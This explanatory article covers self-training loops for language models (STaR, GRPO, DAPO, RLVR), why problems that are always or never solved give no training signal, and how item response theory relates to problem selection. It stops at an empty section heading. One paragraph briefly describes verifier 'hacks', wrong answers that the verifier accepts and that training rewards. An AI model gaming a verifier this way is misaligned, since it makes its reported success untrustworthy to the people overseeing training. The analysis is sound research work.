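# Why self-improvement loops learn only from problems the model sometimes solves

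## How a model trains on its own checked answers

A large language model can supply much of its own training material in subjects where a program can check the answer. The model attempts a set of problems, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the right ones. The adjusted model then attempts problems again. Developers have run loops of this kind since at least 2022, mostly in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer takes much less work than writing out a solution by hand. In August 2026, *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, a paper on building tasks for AI agents, described the reinforcement-learning version as a mainstay of current training for reasoning and agent work.

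The loop needs known answers or tests to check the model's attempts, but nobody has to write out the reasoning. It depends on luck at the start, because the model has to produce a correct attempt before training can make correct attempts more common.

### One round of the loop

Suppose the problem set contains a competition question whose answer is 204. The model writes a solution that ends in a number. One complete solution is called an attempt, or rollout. The software picks each word at random, according to probabilities the model assigns, so a second attempt at the same question may use different steps and reach a different answer. Most training runs therefore collect several attempts at each problem.

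A verifier then marks the model's answers. For the competition question, it is an answer checker that compares the final number with 204. For code it is usually a suite of tests, and for formal mathematics it is a proof checker. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

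The mark covers only what the verifier inspects, so an answer checker still gives a 1 to a solution that reaches the right answer by luck after a wrong step. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls an accepted wrong response a "hack" and points out that the training objective counts acceptances, so it treats hacks and correct responses the same. How much this matters depends on the task. Random guesses are right a fifth of the time on a five-way multiple-choice test, but the risk looks smaller on free-answer mathematics. Yue and colleagues read an untrained model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

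In the last step, the training algorithm uses the marks to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output probabilities. The next round starts with the updated model.

### Keeping the right attempts

The simplest update discards the wrong attempts and fine-tunes the model on the right ones, which means training it further to reproduce them. Success-filtered self-training repeats this over many rounds. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced its best-known early form, which builds on an older reinforcement-learning technique called expert iteration. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey, still uses STaR as an example of what it calls generate-then-filter.

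Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and put about ten worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in its prompt. The model attempted each question once. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the attempts that ended in the correct answer, then had the fine-tuned model attempt the questions again. They repeated this process until performance stopped rising. They restarted from the original model each round to avoid overfitting, so gains from earlier rounds could carry over only through the new training set.

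A question the model never answered correctly added nothing to the training set. The researchers wrote that "improvement ends when the model fails to solve new problems". To address this, they showed the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it, a method they called rationalization. If the new attempt reached the answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had solved the problem unaided.

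On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples and no training. The plain loop raised the score to 68.8%, and the loop with rationalization raised it to 72.5%. Rationalization also increased the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rationalization raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and showing the model the answers added only 0.5% of the training questions. Perhaps this is because it is easier to justify the right option among five than to work out the steps of a long calculation from its final number.

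In the plain loop, the model got no hints on the addition problems it failed, though its prompt included worked examples of every length. Its accuracy on sums of a given length stayed poor until it was good at sums one digit shorter, and then rose.

STaR discarded some questions that the model could sometimes solve. The model made a single attempt at each question at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, so a question it might have solved once in fifty tries usually looked the same as one it could never solve. Zelikman and colleagues tried higher temperatures to find more solutions, but this produced worse models because more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning.

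### Rewarding right attempts against wrong ones

Filtering discards the wrong attempts, which are evidence of what the model should do less often. Reinforcement learning can use both right and wrong attempts by treating each mark as a reward and shifting probability from attempts with lower rewards to those with higher rewards.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the version in which the reward comes directly from a verifier. Previously, the standard practice was to use a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The Tulu team replaced it with a function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and zero otherwise, and applied this to roughly 30,000 prompts. They saw the method as a simplified form of earlier bootstrapping approaches, including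 STaR.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm most people now associate with RLVR, is slightly older than the name RLVR. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*. Tulu 3 used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which typically trains an extra network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of attempts at one problem and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, scaled by the spread within the group. With 64 attempts per question, GRPO raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on worked solutions from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The rewards came from a learned reward model, so this was not yet RLVR. In a comparison on a smaller model, GRPO also beat a filtering loop that sampled from the continually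 updated model. Shao and colleagues attributed the difference to GRPO's graded scores and its penalties for bad attempts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) combined GRPO with a verifier, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity partly to that model's success. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model that had not been fine-tuned on human-written reasoning, using rule-based rewards for correct mathematics answers, code that passed test cases, and responses in the required format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of more than five million attempts. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

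Claims about what such training adds need to compare the trained model with the base model, which is the model as it was before the self-training under study. The base model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero had only been pretrained, while the one in the DeepSeekMath experiment had already been trained on worked solutions.

### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate, p, is the probability that the verifier marks a single attempt by the current model at a given problem as correct. It depends on both the model and the problem, so it changes as the model trains. It cannot be observed directly. As *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes, a training run gives only the fraction of sampled attempts that succeed. If none of 16 attempts succeeds, the pass rate could be zero, but it could also be several percent.

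A companion measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The attempts are independent draws, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a probability p = 0.02 of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 2%. Its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. The model needs 228 attempts to have a 99% chance of at least one success.

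In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a programming model called Codex on 164 hand-written problems, using the pass@k metric, which they credit to Kulal and colleagues. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had had a pass rate of 28.8%, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the pass rates must have varied widely. The paper gives three example problems with pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and most of the problems still unsolved after 100 attempts must have had rates of a few percent at best. A benchmark score averages over these differences, but they matter in self-training because it acts on individual problems.

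The formula also gives the chance that a question gets into a filtered training set. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that draws up to m attempts at a question, keeps the first that the verifier accepts, and drops the question if none is accepted. The loop keeps a question with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m, so a better model keeps more questions per round and has more to train on in the next. In this analysis, the feedback sustains improvement for a while and then levels off.

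### Four problems, sixteen attempts each

Put four problems through one round, with the 16 attempts per problem that DeepSeek used.

| Problem | Pass rate | Expected right attempts | Chance of a mix of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0.02 | 0.32 | 28% |
| C | 0.5 | 8 | over 99.99% |
| D | 1 | 16 | 0% |

A filter keeps none of the attempts at problem A. The model learns nothing from A under GRPO either, because every attempt's reward equals the group average. The same is true under GRPO for D, where all 16 attempts are right. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that uniform groups, in which the attempts are all right or all wrong, contribute nothing to the update in GRPO and related algorithms.

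Success-filtered training does add the model's attempts at D to the training set. Training on them mostly reinforces what the model already does, and the pass rate on D has no room to rise. STaR restarts from the original model each round, so problems like D still help to preserve earlier gains.

Problem C changes the model in practically every round. With B, all 16 attempts fail about 72 times in 100, and the problem then has no effect on the model, just like A. Otherwise at least one attempt succeeds, usually only one, and the update makes that route to the answer more likely. If a DeepSeek-sized step consisted of 32 problems like B, about nine would affect the model and the other 23 would waste computing time. Raising the number of attempts to 64 gives each problem a 73% chance of at least one success, but requires four times as much sampling.

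According to *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, practitioners routinely discard tasks that the model always or never solves. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that trains only on groups of attempts that include at least one right and one wrong answer.

A pass rate of exactly zero is an idealisation. Liu and colleagues assume that every question's pass rate is above zero, because a language model can in principle give some probability to any reasonable text, including a correct solution. But for a run that makes 16 attempts, a pass rate of one in a billion is effectively zero.

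### The question and three views

The update therefore gets its signal from problems like B and C. But the model uses the same weights for all four problems, so training on C can also change how it handles A. Can a model that learns only from problems it sometimes solves keep progressing to problems it had never solved, or does it run out of useful problems and stall?

One view, set out mainly by Yue and colleagues, is that the loop only makes right answers more frequent on problems the base model can already solve, meaning those it solves at least once in some large, stated number of attempts. On this view, the loop does not add problems to that set. A second view is that the loop expands the set without added help. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice that makes basic skills more reliable can bring problems that combine those skills within range. A third view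 is that the hardest problems need added help. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) uses expert solutions worked into the model's own reasoning, while *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) uses new problems that a teacher model writes to suit the learner.

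## Why the training signal vanishes when every attempt gets the same mark

The three views differ on how far the loop can take a model, but they agree that GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of attempts that all get the same mark. This follows from how GRPO scores attempts.

### Scoring a group of eight

GRPO gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

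The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If one of eight attempts at a problem is right, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33 = +2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33 = −0.38.

The algorithm shifts probability in proportion to these advantages, so the one success counts as much as the seven failures combined. When four attempts are right and four are wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1.

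If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage comes out as zero. Eight successes give the same result. Penalizing failure more heavily doesn't help, because if a wrong answer earns −1 instead of 0, the mean of eight failures is also −1 and the advantages are still zero.

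Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, turned this arithmetic into an identity. If k of G attempts are right, GRPO's reward-driven update for the problem is

√(k(G − k))/G × (average direction that favors the right attempts − average direction that favors the wrong ones).

The first factor is the group's standard deviation. It is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one success in eight, and zero when every attempt gets the same mark. A group of eight with a single success therefore gets about two thirds of the weight of an evenly split group. The difficulty with hard problems is getting that one success.

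An algorithm could push the model away from all eight failures, but the marks don't indicate which other answers should become more likely. Because a model's probabilities always add up to 1, an equal push against every attempt cancels out on average. Methods that learn from uniform groups need information besides the marks.

### The chance of a mixed group

All G attempts succeed with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong attempts is therefore

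1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The probability that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures is 99% at a pass rate of 0.5, 57% at 0.1, 7.7% at 0.01 and 0.8% at 0.001. This probability is symmetric around a pass rate of 0.5, so it is also 7.7% at 0.99. At a pass rate of 0.001, the model needs 693 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that records how often the open model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts at each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give a uniform group, falling to 32% with groups of 16 and 17% with groups of 64. Bay and Yearick treat 11.2% of the problems as uniform at any group size, because the model got all 64 attempts right (7.2% of problems) or all 64 wrong (4.0%). That share is probably too high, because a model that solves a problem 1% of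 the time will fail 64 times in a row slightly more often than not. With more attempts, the model would solve some of the problems it got wrong all 64 times.

### Two causes of slow learning on hard problems

Uniform groups are only part of the story. Even with unlimited attempts, some training objectives give hard problems very little weight. To compare objectives, it helps to measure progress in log-odds:

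logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

Pass rates bunch up near 0 and 1, while log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Going from a pass rate of 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large a step in log-odds as going from 33% to 50%. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises a quantity fastest. Calculus then gives

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇logit(p).

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong mark, and test theory uses it as a measure called Fisher information. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and is almost equal to p when p is close to zero.

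Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular algorithms differ only in which increasing function of p they maximize. Plain policy gradient maximizes p itself, so it weights the log-odds gradient by p(1 − p). With large groups, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p. The derivative of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and multiplying it by p(1 − p) gives a weight of √(p(1 − p)). A method that averages over only a problem's correct attempts, as some forms of success-filtered self-training do, approximately maximizes log p. Its weight is 1 − p, which approaches 1 as problems get harder.

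On paper, then, maximizing log p removes the problem. In practice m attempts contain no success with probability (1 − p)^m, and the method then has nothing to average. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what the average over successes really optimizes when the number of attempts is finite. In log-odds terms, their result gives a weight of

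(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)^m].

This formula separates the two causes. The first factor comes from the choice of objective. The second is the chance that the sample contains at least one success, which no objective can raise.

The table lists each method's weight on the log-odds gradient. The expected weight for plain policy gradient does not depend on the number of attempts.

| Pass rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, unlimited attempts | GRPO, 8 attempts | log p, unlimited attempts | log p, 8 attempts |
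|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.026 | 0.99 | 0.076 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.0026 | 0.999 | 0.0080 |

At a pass rate p of 0.001, the ideal weight for log p is a thousand times that of plain policy gradient, but with eight attempts the weight is only eight times as large. For a fixed number of attempts, all three methods give very hard problems a weight roughly proportional to p. A better objective multiplies that weight by a constant, which grows with the number of attempts.

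The constant can still matter a lot. Tajwar and Zeng's team tested this on ImageNet, a photo-labeling task in which they could also maximize log p exactly. Plain policy gradient made little progress from a low starting accuracy, even with many attempts per image. The team's own method, MaxRL, learned from equally rare successes and, with enough attempts, came close to the results of exact training. In a second test, on a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with four attempts per maze beat a policy-gradient method with 128. But MaxRL still needed some successes to learn from, so the team first gave the maze model a short round of supervised training to keep its pass rate from starting at zero.

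Davis and Recht are less impressed by the choice of function. They see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself, since a model that always answers correctly is the best solution for all of them. But the ImageNet and maze results suggest that the choice matters when training stops well short of that solution. There is no disagreement about the second cause. If neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, Davis and Recht write, "No sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint."

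Giving extreme problems more weight does not always help either. Foster and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that the expected gain from one small step has an upper bound proportional to p(1 − p) if GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it removes p from the bound, but they note that several teams trying to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero got much better results without the division.

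### How quickly a pass rate rises

The log-odds weights also show how fast GRPO can improve a problem. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a simplified model in which each problem has a single adjustable number, its log-odds of success. With large groups and a perfect verifier, GRPO raises the log-odds at a speed proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The pass rate itself moves p(1 − p) times as fast as the log-odds. Multiplying the two gives

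speed of change in p ∝ [p(1 − p)]^(3/2).

The model therefore improves about 127 times as fast on a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 as on one with a pass rate of 0.01, and about 4,000 times as fast as on one with a pass rate of 0.001.

The waiting times are less extreme than those ratios, because a low pass rate rises faster as it increases. Solving the equation shows that climbing from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 12 times as long as climbing from 0.1 to 0.5. This assumes groups large enough to include the rare successes. In groups of eight, the speed at very low pass rates is proportional to p² instead, so the climb takes much longer.

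In this mathematical model, a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1 never changes. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can reweight the reasoning a base model already has but "cannot reliably expand capability beyond its initial support". An unsolved problem does get no training signal from its own marks, but the mathematical model doesn't establish the conclusion about capability, because it assumes that practice on one problem can't affect another. In a language model it can, so the equation leaves open whether training on solvable problems will raise the pass rate on an unsolved one.

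### How much of a training run teaches nothing

Uniform groups are common in training. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a standard GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight attempts. All the rewards were the same in 9,922 of the 16,882 recorded training steps, or 59%. That share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. The model generated more than 46 million tokens (word fragments) for these uniform groups.

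The waste grows as the model improves, partly because the model begins to solve some problems on every attempt, and those problems stop providing a training signal. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of problems with only correct attempts rose throughout training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such runs, recommends logging the share of groups of attempts that all get the same mark from the first step, since other measurements can look normal after learning has stopped.

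Problems that the model fails on every attempt can be slow to become ones it sometimes solves. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) counted these problems before and after one pass of GRPO through the training data.

| Model size | Training problems | All attempts failed, before | All attempts failed, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
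| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

On the harder DAPO-MATH set, more than three quarters of the problems gave no reward signal even after a full pass. The share fell in all four cases, so the model either became able to solve some of these problems or succeeded on them by chance. One pass is too short to tell whether the share would keep falling.

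A problem labeled "hard" can still contribute to training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 problems through five GRPO runs of 120 steps each. Problems labeled "unlearnable" gave uniform groups in 68% of their appearances and a usable signal in the other 32%. The rate of uniform groups was 53% for "learnable" problems and 21% for easy ones.

Mixed groups can also direct much of the training toward problems the model already solves almost every time. GRPO weights ∇p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoftmaxGRPO* that this alone does not prove waste, because ∇p shrinks at the same time. They therefore measured where the updates went while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 36.4% of GRPO's gradient budget went to problems with a pass rate of at least 0.9,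 and only 4.7% to those below 0.2. On Countdown, a number puzzle with fewer nearly solved problems, the share at 0.9 or above was 9.6%. The waste therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems as well as on the formula.

Hernandez and colleagues replaced GRPO's standardized advantages with ones that bound the weight on easy problems. This cut nearly solved problems' share of the budget to 10.0% on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.8% on GSM8K and from 57.7% to 58.1% on Countdown. These gains are modest for such a large shift, perhaps because updates on nearly solved problems still help, for example by making a model more consistent.

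### What is left in the update

The weights can change even when all eight attempts get the same mark. The original version of GRPO also penalizes the current model for diverging from a fixed reference model, usually the model from the start of training. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It does not depend on the marks, so it still applies when all the advantages are zero.

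The penalty works against learning anything new. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so the penalty has no effect. Later, after other problems have changed the model, the penalty pulls it back toward the reference. Agrawal and colleagues warn that on hard problems this can cause the model to drift or even unlearn.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests this directly. The researchers sampled 512 attempts per problem from a small mathematics model and selected 190 MATH problems on which the attempts were all correct or all wrong. When they trained the model on these problems alone, the KL term dominated the updates and the model's ability did not grow. The unsolved problems are the real test, because the model had no room to improve on the ones it always solved. The result fits the formula and shows no sign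 that the KL penalty produced useful learning.

Some newer systems, DAPO among them, drop the KL term altogether. A uniform group then adds nothing to the gradient.

### Filtering out uniform groups

DAPO uses dynamic sampling to fill each batch with mixed groups. It draws more problems than it needs, discards the groups in which every attempt got the same mark, and keeps drawing until the batch is full. Without this step, those groups would take up places in the batch, so each update would be based on fewer problems and be noisier.

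The DAPO team added several techniques to GRPO one after another. The last, dynamic sampling, raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, though that gain may partly depend on the earlier techniques. The extra sampling barely changed the total training time, because most of the waiting in each step was already for a few very long attempts, and the run needed fewer steps.

Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, found that dynamic sampling generated 2.4 to 2.9 times as many attempts as plain GRPO for the same number of updates. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found in a small experiment that dynamic sampling used more computation without improving accuracy. That result deserves little weight. To explain it, the paper suggests that the filter can remove a problem's correct answers and leave the wrong ones, but DAPO's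 filter keeps or discards whole groups.

Filtering saves computing time on updates that have no reward signal, but the system still has to generate and mark each group before it can tell whether the marks are uniform. Filtering also does not change what the model learns on average, so it does not help the model solve the problems it always fails. Okonkwo and colleagues show that discarding uniform groups only rescales the expected reward-driven update, as one would expect, since those groups contributed zero to it.

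Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tried several filters on a 3-billion-parameter model. When they removed only the groups in which every attempt failed, the model scored 57.0% on MATH500, a 500-problem test, compared with 57.2% for plain GRPO. They got better results when they also dropped the easiest problems, for example by keeping only those with pass rates between 25% and 75%. With that filter, they beat plain GRPO in less than half as many updates.

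A narrow band excludes some hard problems that the model could solve with more attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards most hard problems before the model can solve them once, because it gives every problem the same number of attempts. It instead varies the number of attempts and gives hard problems more. This works as long as the available compute allows enough attempts to find a success. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 needs 100 attempts on average for a first success, and one with a pass rate of one in a million needs a million.

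## What item response theory and active learning say about choosing problems

Making more attempts at a hard problem can produce a group with both successes and failures, but choosing a different problem often takes less compute. Test designers faced a similar choice long before language models existed, because an exam has limited room and they wanted the questions that reveal the most about the test-taker. Item response theory, the branch of statistics they developed for this, favors questions that the test-taker has about an even chance of getting right. Its formula for how much a question reveals contains the same p(1 − p) factor as policy gradients. This match does not prove that problems the model solves half the time are the best for training, because a question that measures ability well may not be the one that improves it most.

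### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker one number, ability, and each question one number, difficulty:

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

The chance of a right answer, p, depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, and this gap equals the log-odds of success, logit(p). When ability and difficulty are equal, p is 50%. It rises to about 95% when ability is three units above difficulty and falls to about 5% when ability is three units below.

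The two-parameter model adds a number a, called discrimination, for each question:

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty)).

When a is high, the chance of success climbs steeply around the question's difficulty, so the question separates people just above that level from people just below it. An ambiguous question has a low a.

Fisher information measures how much one answer reveals about ability. Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-probability of the observed answer is x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to ability works out to a(x − p). This slope shows how hard the answer pulls the ability estimate up or down. It averages zero, and its variance is the Fisher information:

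I = a²p(1 − p).

If a test-taker has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly, a right answer barely changes the estimate of their ability, and a wrong answer, which would change it a lot, almost never happens. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information, summed over questions. The table illustrates this for a = 1.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Fisher information | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
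|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 602 |

Questions that are too hard by the same margin give just as little information. Doubling the discrimination parameter a from 1 to 2 raises the information from 0.25 to 1 at a gap of 0, but lowers it from 0.045 to 0.01 at a gap of 3, because a steeper curve flattens out sooner.

Computerized adaptive testing uses the formula to choose each question. The software starts with a rough estimate of the test-taker's ability, asks the question that is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats until the standard error falls below a preset limit. Under the Rasch model, the best next question is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate. Strong students soon get harder questions than weak students do, but both groups answer about half of their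 questions correctly.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) used adaptive testing to rank language models. It extended the method from right-or-wrong marks to continuous scores, such as ratings of a translation, and stopped testing once the order of the models was clear. With 2% of the usual test items, its rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with those from the full tests, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen items. Someone first has to measure the difficulty of the items, and it takes about 70 model evaluations for the method to save as much work as that requires.

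### Uncertainty sampling

Active learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to reduce the cost of labeling data. A developer may have a million unlabeled photos but must pay a person to label each one. The simplest way to choose photos is uncertainty sampling, in which the developer trains a classifier on the labels so far, then pays for labels on the photos where its predictions are least certain. With two possible labels, those are the photos for which the classifier gives each label a probability near 50%.

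A predictable label provides little information. When a classifier gives a label a 50% probability, learning the true label provides 1 bit of information on average. At 99%, it provides 0.08 bits. For logistic regression, a common classifier with the same curve as the Rasch model, the information a case provides about the classifier's weights also contains the factor p(1 − p).

A well-known weakness of uncertainty sampling is that a model's predicted probability can be near 50% because nobody could label the case reliably, as with a badly blurred photo. Self-training has a similar problem, since a model that guesses blindly on a yes-or-no question also has a pass rate of 50%. Rewarding its lucky guesses doesn't give it a better way to answer, even though the pass rate makes the question look ideal for training.

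### Where the analogy breaks down

The Rasch model is designed to measure ability and treats it as fixed during the test, so it doesn't describe learning. At most, it predicts how a change in ability would affect pass rates. The slope of the pass rate p with respect to ability is also p(1 − p), so a slight rise in ability raises pass rates most on problems near 50%. A developer can use this to predict where an improvement will show up first, but not to choose which problems to practice to produce it. The p(1 − p) factor in policy gradients does describe an effect of practice, but it multiplies the sensitivity of the log-odds of passing to the trained model's weights, which can differ between two problems with the same pass rate.

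Active learning also differs from RLVR, but in the feedback the model receives. A label gives the classifier new information, and it helps most when it contradicts a confident prediction. Uncertainty sampling skips confident cases only because a reasonably good classifier is rarely wrong about them. In RLVR, the model gets only a grade on its own attempt, so a problem it always fails doesn't show it the right answer, however badly mistaken it is.

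Active learning and RLVR also differ in which step takes the most resources. In active learning, a classifier can compute its own uncertainty with very little compute, but labels are expensive. In RLVR, the developer already has the answers, but generating attempts takes a lot of compute, and the developer needs attempts just to estimate the pass rate. Much of the research on problem selection tries to reduce the compute spent on that estimate.

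*ZPD Detector* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rasch model to choose examples for ordinary fine-tuning on written answers. In this setting, which is closer to active learning, even a problem the model always fails comes with a correct answer to learn from. The method estimates difficulty mainly from how improbable the written answer is under the model, and keeps the examples with the highest p(1 − p). When it selected a tenth of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama-3-8B reached 57.7%, compared with 55.8% for a random tenth and 58.1% for the whole set. With 1% of GSM8K, the method did no better than random selection for Qwen3-8B. Preferring problems of middling difficulty can therefore help even when hard examples carry a signal, but the benefit is modest.

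Practice transfers unevenly between problems, but the Rasch model also assumes that a single number describes the ability of the model being trained. Under that assumption, practice on any problem that raised this number would raise the pass rate on every other problem, including ones the model has never solved. One can still check whether problems at least keep their order of difficulty as the model improves.

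Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, sampling 32 attempts at each problem at every checkpoint. The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%, and the initial and final rankings of the problems had a correlation of 0.81, so the order mostly held. But only 56 of the 270 problems that started with pass rates between 37.5% and 62.5% were still in that range at the end. The Rasch model predicts roughly this pattern when ability rises, and it means that a list of medium problems drawn up before training goes out of date.

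Li and colleagues also report that pass rates on 53% of the problems reversed direction at least once, counting changes of 12.5 percentage points or more. Much of that could be noise, because with 32 attempts, two measurements of an unchanged 50% pass rate typically differ by about 12.5 points. When they counted only changes of 25 points or more, the share fell to 5%.

### Why another derivation gives 85%

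Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, derived the accuracy at which learners that use gradient descent to sort cases into two categories improve fastest. It is about 85%, well above 50%.

Suppose a learner has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, from evidence of strength m. The learner's perception adds bell-shaped noise, and its precision s is 1 divided by the standard deviation of that noise. The learner is right with probability Φ(sm), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As training raises s, accuracy rises by m × φ(sm) per unit of s, where φ is the bell curve itself. This rate is zero when m is zero, because there is nothing to perceive, and almost zero when m is large, because the learner is already right. For a given s, the rate peaks at sm = 1, where accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%.

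The two-parameter model shows why the answers differ. In the argument for 50%, practice raises ability, which adds the same amount to every gap between ability and difficulty. In the argument for 85%, practice multiplies the gap, which amounts to raising the discrimination a. With a logistic curve, the chance of success then rises at the rate

(ability − difficulty) × p(1 − p),

which is zero at a pass rate of 50% and highest at 82%. The remaining difference from 84% comes from the shape of the noise.

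Having only two categories also matters. A learner that chooses between two categories and is right half the time is just guessing, whereas a model that gets a free-answer mathematics problem right half the time has considerable skill. When there are only two possible answers, marking one wrong also reveals the right one, but in a mathematics problem it rules out just one of countless answers. So there is little reason to adopt 85% as a target for RLVR. But the derivation does show that 50% is not always the best pass rate, since the best rate depends on what practice changes in the learner.

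Bae and colleagues offered a separate argument for 50%, and it is weaker than it looks. They compared the initial model with the model that would best balance reward against a KL penalty of strength β. According to their proposition, the KL divergence between the two is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), a quantity that peaks at 50%. Their own exact formula for the divergence is

log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β.

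For β = 1 and p = 0.5 this gives 0.120, which is below the proposition's claimed minimum of 0.125. The proposition holds only as an approximation when the penalty is strong. With β = 0.1, the exact divergence peaks at a pass rate of about 10%, and many training runs use an even weaker penalty or none. That doesn't make 10% the best target, because a larger divergence means the model has further to move, which doesn't imply that it learns faster. The case for a particular range of pass rates therefore has to rest on experiments.

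### Ways to find medium problems

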